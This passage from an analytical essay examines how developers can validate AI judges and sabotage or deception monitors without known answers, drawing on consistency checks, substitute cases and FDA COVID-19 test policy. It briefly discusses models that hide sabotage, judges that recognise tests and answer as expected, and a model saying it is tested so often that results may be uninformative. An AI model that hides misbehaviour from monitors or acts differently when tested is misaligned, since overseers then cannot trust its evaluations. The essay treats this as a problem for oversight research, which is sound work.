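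The idea is sound, but the example in the paper is mistaken. GPT-4 and a panel of people had graded 25 pairs of answers as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't both have been right more than half the time on every label. But the grades are compatible with an answer key of 6 As, 14 Bs and 5 ties, on which GPT-4 gets 5, 10 and 5 right and the panel gets 4, 14 and 3 right. Both are above half on every label, so the alarm should not have gone off.

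An alarm can be useful even when judges rarely disagree. Suppose one monitor flags 10% of transcripts and another flags 1% of the same transcripts, and the developer requires both to have a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and a specificity of at least 0.95. If the first monitor meets the requirement, the inequality given earlier for prevalence implies that at least 5.3% of the transcripts are deceptive. If the second meets it, at most 1.25% are. These ranges don't overlap, so the developer can conclude without labelling any transcripts that at least one monitor fails the requirement.

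The alarm can't identify the faulty judge. It also stays silent when all the judges make the same mistake, and the measurements of shared errors suggest this will happen often. A developer can use an alarm as a reason to stop and investigate, but should not treat silence as evidence that the judges are accurate.

### Consistency checks

A single judge can also contradict itself. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in models whose individual answers people can't verify. They used rules for how the correct outputs must be related when the inputs are related in a particular way. When a model's outputs break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

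They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a chess position with no pawns and no castling can't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and its ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 cases. A search designed to find such differences turned up as many as nine times more than random sampling did.

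Language models were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the same suspect was given a worse criminal record. Current models would probably do better on these particular tests.

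Anyone can design similar checks for a judge. Adding an act of sabotage to a transcript should not lower a monitor's severity score, and a judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Other consistency checks include swapping the order of two answers and the later test by Usami and colleagues, which gives the judge two identical answers.

Some checks also give a minimum error rate without using any known correct answers. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in JudgeBench, GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 38% of pairs. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so GPT-4o mini was wrong at least 19% of the time, averaged over both orders.

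Passing the checks proves much less, since even a monitor that gives every transcript the same score can pass some of them. Improving a model's results on one check also may not improve its results on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, failures on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Keeping some checks in reserve while revising a prompt is therefore worthwhile, as it is with reference items.

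### Substitute cases

Developers who have no known answers for the real cases may have them for similar ones. For example, they can test a judge of advanced proofs on easier proofs that experts can check. To apply the result to harder proofs, they have to assume that the judge's accuracy declines gradually with difficulty and that harder proofs don't contain new kinds of mistakes.

The developer can partly test this assumption by sorting the checkable proofs by difficulty, using the easier ones to predict the judge's accuracy on the hardest, and then measuring that accuracy. If the prediction is wrong, the developer has little reason to trust a prediction about proofs that nobody can check. A correct prediction supports extrapolating a little further, but not to arbitrarily hard proofs.

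A developer can also test a judge on problems that were once open but now have answers, or on forecasts about events that have since happened. Companies sometimes evaluate diagnostic tests in a similar way, using stored specimens. FDA accepts claims about sensitivity and specificity from such specimens only if they represent the intended patients, including the unclear cases. Solved problems may be easier than those that remain open, and the judge may have seen their solutions in training. A good result is therefore weak evidence about open problems unless the developer can rule out both possibilities.

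For rare failures such as sabotage, developers can create test cases by instructing a model to misbehave or by planting errors. Lewis and Torgerson warn that a test can be accurate on laboratory samples of known status and still do badly on people chosen at random from a population. Likewise, a judge that catches sabotage produced on request may miss sabotage by a model that is trying to hide it.

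Finding groups in which nearly every case has the same answer can also help. Hui and Walter cite a suggestion from 1969 that researchers estimate a new test's false-positive rate where the disease is rare and its false-negative rate where it is common. A developer could run a monitor on tasks that give a model no opportunity for sabotage, where any flag is almost certainly false. But those tasks, like the healthy volunteers in a medical study, may be unusually easy to classify.

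All of these substitutes, like reference sets filtered to clear cases, are more useful for rejecting judges than for approving them. Even a judge's failure can mislead if the manufactured sabotage is so artificial that it looks like a harmless mistake.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's results only where the labelled cases cover the cases of interest, and otherwise reporting a range. The same approach works for sensitivity. If the substitute cases represent a share s of real failures, and the judge catches a share Se of the substitutes, then

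s × Se ≤ real sensitivity ≤ s × Se + (1 − s)

If a judge catches 90% of the manufactured sabotage, and those examples represent 70% of real sabotage, its sensitivity to real sabotage is between 63% and 93%. The 70% is an expert's guess, because nobody has a collection of real cases to compare with the manufactured ones. If the guess were 40%, the range would be 36% to 96%.

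## Using a judge before it can be validated

A developer may have to decide today whether to switch on a monitor, knowing only that it catches between 36% and 96% of sabotage. The fifth premise of the argument for validation is that using an untested judge does more harm than waiting. American regulators faced this choice with two kinds of COVID-19 test in early 2020, and had problems both when they waited for validation and when they went ahead without it.

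### Antibody tests on sale before review

Antibody tests look for signs of a past infection in the blood and can't diagnose a current one. On March 16, 2020, FDA allowed companies to sell COVID-19 antibody tests without its review. A company had to validate its test, notify FDA, and warn users that FDA had not reviewed it and that the results couldn't diagnose an infection. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by FDA officials Shah and Shuren, explains that early tests could help show how far the virus had spread, and that a looser rule seemed acceptable for tests not meant for diagnosis.

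Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told FDA of their plans, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports that 164 commercial tests were on sale by the end of April. Some sellers claimed an FDA approval that no antibody test had, and some marketed their tests for diagnosis.

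Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute began testing the kits independently, using 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. The institute said at least two laboratories had checked every sample. By May 4, it had sent FDA results for 13 kits, and FDA had authorised 12 tests. That day, FDA tightened the policy, giving companies 10 business days to apply for authorisation and recommending minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity.

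FDA later found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute had evaluated lacked adequate performance data. By February 2021, FDA had removed 225 tests from its public list, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert. Two senior officials then called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed sales without review. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints extracts from their article.

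Removal from the list doesn't prove that a test was inaccurate, because FDA also required companies that didn't apply to stop selling. The policy had required every company to validate its test first, so the episode is stronger evidence against postponing outside review than against skipping validation altogether. It suggests that a developer's assurance that its judge works is weak evidence until someone else can check it.

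The institute's panel was small, but a panel of that size can quickly reject a bad judge. A judge that catches only half of positive items has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching 24 or more out of 30. Approving a good judge is harder. One antibody test in FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance* classified all 110 samples correctly, but the 80 negative samples were too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 5%. If 5% of a population had antibodies, the share of the test's positive results that were correct could be anywhere from about 50% to 100%.

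### A virus test that few laboratories could use

FDA authorised the first test for the virus itself, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on February 4, 2020. Within a week, laboratories reported that one of the test's components didn't work properly. FDA eventually traced the problem to contamination during manufacturing. On February 21, FDA learned that only seven public health laboratories were using the test. It didn't authorise another test until February 29.

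Many laboratories didn't know that they could apply to use their own tests, and those that tried had trouble finding samples with known answers. The Office of Inspector General surveyed test developers, and 173 of the 226 who had looked for such samples said that finding them was at least somewhat challenging. FDA responded by accepting more artificial samples, which developers made by adding viral material to human specimens. These are less reliable than patients' samples, much as planted errors are a weaker test of a judge than real ones.

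On February 29, FDA also let qualified laboratories start testing patients as soon as they had validated a test and notified the agency, with 15 business days to send in a full application. By May 11, 245 laboratories had used this route. Some of these tests were also flawed. Of the first seven laboratories, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. FDA later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications for laboratories' own tests.

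Even so, haste was easier to justify for virus tests than for antibody tests. Without a virus test, a doctor often couldn't tell who was infected. A month's delay in antibody tests would have held up researchers' surveys but changed few patients' treatment. The CDC's failure is also poor evidence against validation, since its test was authorised and still went wrong. Much of the harm came from having no authorised alternative.

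The fifth premise therefore depends on what people would do without the judge. A developer loses very little by delaying a leaderboard for a month, but if it leaves a sabotage monitor switched off for that long, it may have nobody watching its agents. An untested monitor can also do harm, however, if the developer cuts back on human review because the monitor seems to be working.

### Four ways to proceed

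| Option | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Withhold the verdicts | Nobody needs them yet, or people can do the work in the meantime |
| Have people judge a sample | The developer needs a rate, or wants to know how many cases the judge misses |
| Use the judge only to sort cases for review | People can check what it flags and can't read everything |
| Publish a narrower claim | Readers need a result now, and part of it doesn't depend on the judge's unknown error rates |

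Letting the judge abstain when its confidence is low is not an option before validation, because setting a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate takes hundreds of labelled items.

Provisional use of a judge needs an end date. FDA planned to revisit its antibody test policy after authorising several tests but set no deadline, and 164 tests reached the market before it did so. Provisional use also needs a check that starts immediately. FDA made testing against its own reference samples a condition of authorisation for virus tests, according to *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*. CLIA similarly requires laboratories to find another way to detect errors when no control material exists.

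Another safeguard is to restrict how people use the results. *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays* recounts that the World Health Organization recommended using rapid antibody tests only for research until evidence supported other uses. For a judge, this could mean sending the transcripts it flags to a reviewer but keeping its verdicts out of training.

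The choice also depends on whether the correct verdicts will arrive later, cost a great deal to obtain now, or may never be known.

### When the answers arrive later

An investment decision may take years to prove right or wrong, and a bad one can turn out well by luck. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) sets out rules for deciding which of a judge's results to publish before the returns are known. Four language models each made 250 simulated trading decisions and explained their reasons. Three judge models scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as how well they respected limits on cash and borrowing.

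Chang and colleagues set their rules before scoring. They measured agreement between the judges with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If the average kappa was at least 0.4, they would publish a ranking. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they would report only that there was a problem with the measurement, and below 0.2 they would stop. They also repeated the ranking with each judge left out in turn.

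Overall agreement was 0.72, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked all four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with every judge and stayed first when Claude was left out as a judge, but the order of the other three changed. Chang and colleagues therefore added a fourth judge, as their rules required. Its scores showed no clear difference between the two models being compared, and they reported the bottom three as tied. They also made no headline claim about the criterion on cash and borrowing limits, because agreement on it was only 0.20.

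After that criterion was rewritten to require explicit arithmetic, GPT-5.5 ranked Qwen first on it, ahead of Claude, which had led under the vaguer wording. This ranking comes from one judge and 120 explanations, but it shows why withholding the original result was sensible.

Chang and colleagues also wrote 50 explanations that were short but correct. These scored 1.54 on average, barely above the 1.44 for 50 long, confident and wrong ones, while the models' real explanations averaged 4.35. Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges heavily penalise explanations below about 60 words. This is doubtful, because about 84% of Gemini's real explanations were that short, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' average scores differed by only 0.009 points. The judges may instead have marked the 50 short explanations down for not stating any uncertainty, since doing so was one of the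 six criteria.

High agreement did not prevent the problem, whatever its cause. Rules like these can give a developer good reasons to withhold a result, but they can't show that the models with the best explanations will make the most money.

### Storing verdicts and scoring them later

If outcomes will be known later, the developer can store the judge's verdicts now and score them when the outcomes arrive. Each record should include the item, the verdict, the date, and the exact model and prompt. The developer should also write down in advance which outcome will count as correct and when someone will check it, because otherwise people may choose the outcome that makes the judge look best.

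*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to scientific papers. The researchers gave models evidence from before a cut-off date, without internet access, and asked which papers would later gain the most citations or win awards. Most of these outcomes were already known when the project ran, so it largely simulates waiting for them. Only the forecasts of the next year's benchmark records have to be stored and scored later.

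Ye and colleagues argue that using later outcomes prevents models from recalling answers from training, but their comparison doesn't isolate that benefit. Seven of 11 models predicted awards better for papers published after the cut-off than for earlier ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The two sets of papers probably differed in other ways, such as how common each award was.

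Delayed scoring has practical limits too. A judge that picks the better of two research proposals 60% of the time, about the best result on TASTE, needs roughly 150 settled pairs for an 80% chance of showing that it beats a coin toss. If ten pairs settle each month, that takes 15 months, by which time the developer has probably replaced the judge. The new judge can assess the stored pairs, but it may have learned the outcomes in training.

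If a laboratory funds only what the judge recommends, it will also never learn which good ideas the judge rejected. Funding a few rejected proposals at random would reveal some of those ideas, though a few of the proposals would probably fail.

### When a few answers are available at a high price

Sometimes people can establish the correct verdict for only a small share of cases. The developer then needs to know whether the judge's unknown error rate could change the decision.

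Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, and that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.5 and 0.95. It then misses between 5 and 50 deceptive transcripts. Its specificity is less uncertain. The judge flags fewer than 6% of all transcripts, so its false-positive rate can't be much above 6%, and we can keep the earlier specificity of 0.95. The table counts each false alarm as 1 unit.

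| Cost of a miss | Use the judge, if it misses 5 | Use the judge, if it misses 50 | Ignore everything | Read everything | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 510 | 645 | 300 | 9,900 | Ignore everything |
| 100 | 995 | 5,495 | 10,000 | 9,900 | Use the judge |
| 500 | 2,995 | 25,495 | 50,000 | 9,900 | Depends on the judge |
| 2,000 | 10,495 | 100,495 | 200,000 | 9,900 | Read everything |

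If a miss is between about 10 and 188 times as bad as a false alarm, using the judge is the best choice at every sensitivity in the range. Measuring its sensitivity more precisely would not change this decision, so the developer can start using it immediately. If a miss is more than about 1,880 times as bad, people should read everything, even if the judge catches 95 of the 100.

Between 188 and 1,880, the judge's quality matters. When a miss costs 500 units, reading all the unflagged transcripts pays only if more than about 19 of them are deceptive. The developer can investigate in two steps:

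1. Have people read every flagged transcript and a random 1,000 of the unflagged ones.
2. If at least two of those 1,000 are deceptive, have people read the rest.

This procedure has about a 97% chance of leading to a full reading if the judge missed 50 deceptive transcripts, and about a 9% chance if it missed 5. The expected cost is about 10,300 units with the worse judge and 4,400 with the better one. Knowing the judge's quality in advance would lower these to 9,900 and 2,995, so the procedure comes fairly close to the best choice in both cases.

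A full validation study may not be worth doing for a single batch, because finding 100 deceptive transcripts by random sampling would mean reading the whole batch. The study makes more sense if the developer will use the judge on many later batches, or can build realistic deceptive transcripts without much effort.

Choosing among these options requires knowing roughly how many transcripts are deceptive. A developer who doesn't know should start with the random sample.

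### Publishing a narrower claim

Courts sometimes let an expert report a result but limit how strongly the expert may state it. In a Maryland murder trial, a firearms examiner told the jury without qualification that four bullets and a bullet fragment had come from Kobina Abruquah's revolver. Chief Justice Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, wrote for a 4–3 majority that the evidence did not support such a strong statement. The examiner could say whether the marks were consistent or inconsistent with those from the revolver, but not that the revolver had fired the bullets. The court ordered a new trial.

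Fader accepted that examiners in studies seldom match a bullet to the wrong gun. But the FBI study had also tested whether examiners repeat their answers. The same examiner chose the same category a second time for 79% of same-gun bullet sets and 65% of different-gun sets. Two different examiners agreed on 68% of same-gun sets and 31% of different-gun sets. Some of these disagreements were small, because there are three grades of "inconclusive", but even a looser count raised agreement between examiners to only 77% and 49%. The court also had no evidence that error rates from studies applied to casework.

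The dissenting justices would have upheld the trial judge's decision to admit the testimony. Their position has some force in a courtroom, where the defence can cross-examine the expert. No one cross-examines AI developers about a system card, so they have more reason to word their claims carefully.

The examiners' professional association, AFTE, objected that the court had given only vague guidance on what counts as "unqualified". In 2025 a Maryland appeals court allowed an examiner to say that an unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025). AFTE's complaint seems fair, because a jury that hears "consistent with" doesn't learn how often bullets from other guns would also be consistent. Fader left room for experts to say more about this if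 they have the data.

A developer can often narrow a claim more precisely. Suppose people read all 585 flagged transcripts in the running example and confirm that 90 are deceptive. The developer can then publish any of these claims, depending on what is known about the judge:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| At least 90 of the 10,000 transcripts are deceptive | Nothing about the judge |
| Between 95 and 180 are deceptive | A sensitivity between 0.5 and 0.95 |
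| About 100 are deceptive | A sensitivity close to 0.90 |

The first claim is true even if the judge is bad. But comparing two models this way would be misleading, because the judge may miss more of one model's deception than of the other's.

A carefully worded claim can also be misused. FDA's March policy required a warning that antibody tests could not diagnose an infection, but a month later FDA still had to caution health care providers against using them for diagnosis. Similarly, when a developer publishes a narrow claim about a judge, some readers will probably repeat it as a broader one.

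### When the answer may never arrive

Some verdicts can't be checked against a later outcome or an expert's answer. This may be true of parts of alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals and respects the limits that people intended. Developers want AI to do more of this work because models produce far more behaviour than people can review.

The argument that a judge can't safely be used before it can be validated starts by separating two tasks, deciding what counts as misaligned behaviour and checking whether a model's behaviour fits that description. A judge can do the checking, and a developer can validate that work on labelled examples. But principles such as "be honest" are too general to settle every case. When an agent leaves an embarrassing but minor failure out of its summary, the judge also has to decide what honesty requires, and the developer has no independent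 standard for assessing that decision.

To rely on the judge's decision, the developer would need to know that the judge is aligned, which requires another alignment evaluation and raises the same problem. More testing may not solve it, because a misaligned judge that recognises a test could give the expected answers. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, withheld a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for a related reason. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model said it was being tested so often that Apollo doubted the results would be informative.

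The best argument for using a judge before it can be validated is that people already depend on judgements they can't verify. Biologists don't repeat every experiment their work builds on. Science still produces reliable knowledge because researchers behave fairly predictably and others can find and correct their mistakes. By the same reasoning, a developer can use a judge without proof that it is aligned, as long as it handles unfamiliar cases in a stable way and people can detect its errors and change it.

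One objection is that scientists can be held accountable for their mistakes and a model can't. But accountability is useful largely because it exposes mistakes and discourages people from repeating them, and developers may be able to do both in other ways.

The reply is more convincing about stability than about correction, because consistency checks can test stability without known answers, but someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected. A judge may look correctable when it isn't if it hides its errors during tests or makes the same ones as every other available judge.

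The argument therefore gives strong reason not to let a judge set the standard on its own, but little reason to avoid using one altogether. People can write the definition, have the judge collect cases that the definition doesn't settle, and decide those cases themselves. They should also decide a random sample of the cases that the judge marked as clear, since a judge that gets honesty wrong may never flag a case as unclear.

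The amount of supervision an unvalidated judge needs depends on whether its mistakes can be undone. If it sends a harmless transcript to a reviewer, the reviewer loses a few minutes. But suppose a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts and then uses that model to judge its successor. An error in how the first judge assesses honesty could then spread through several generations of models before anyone notices.
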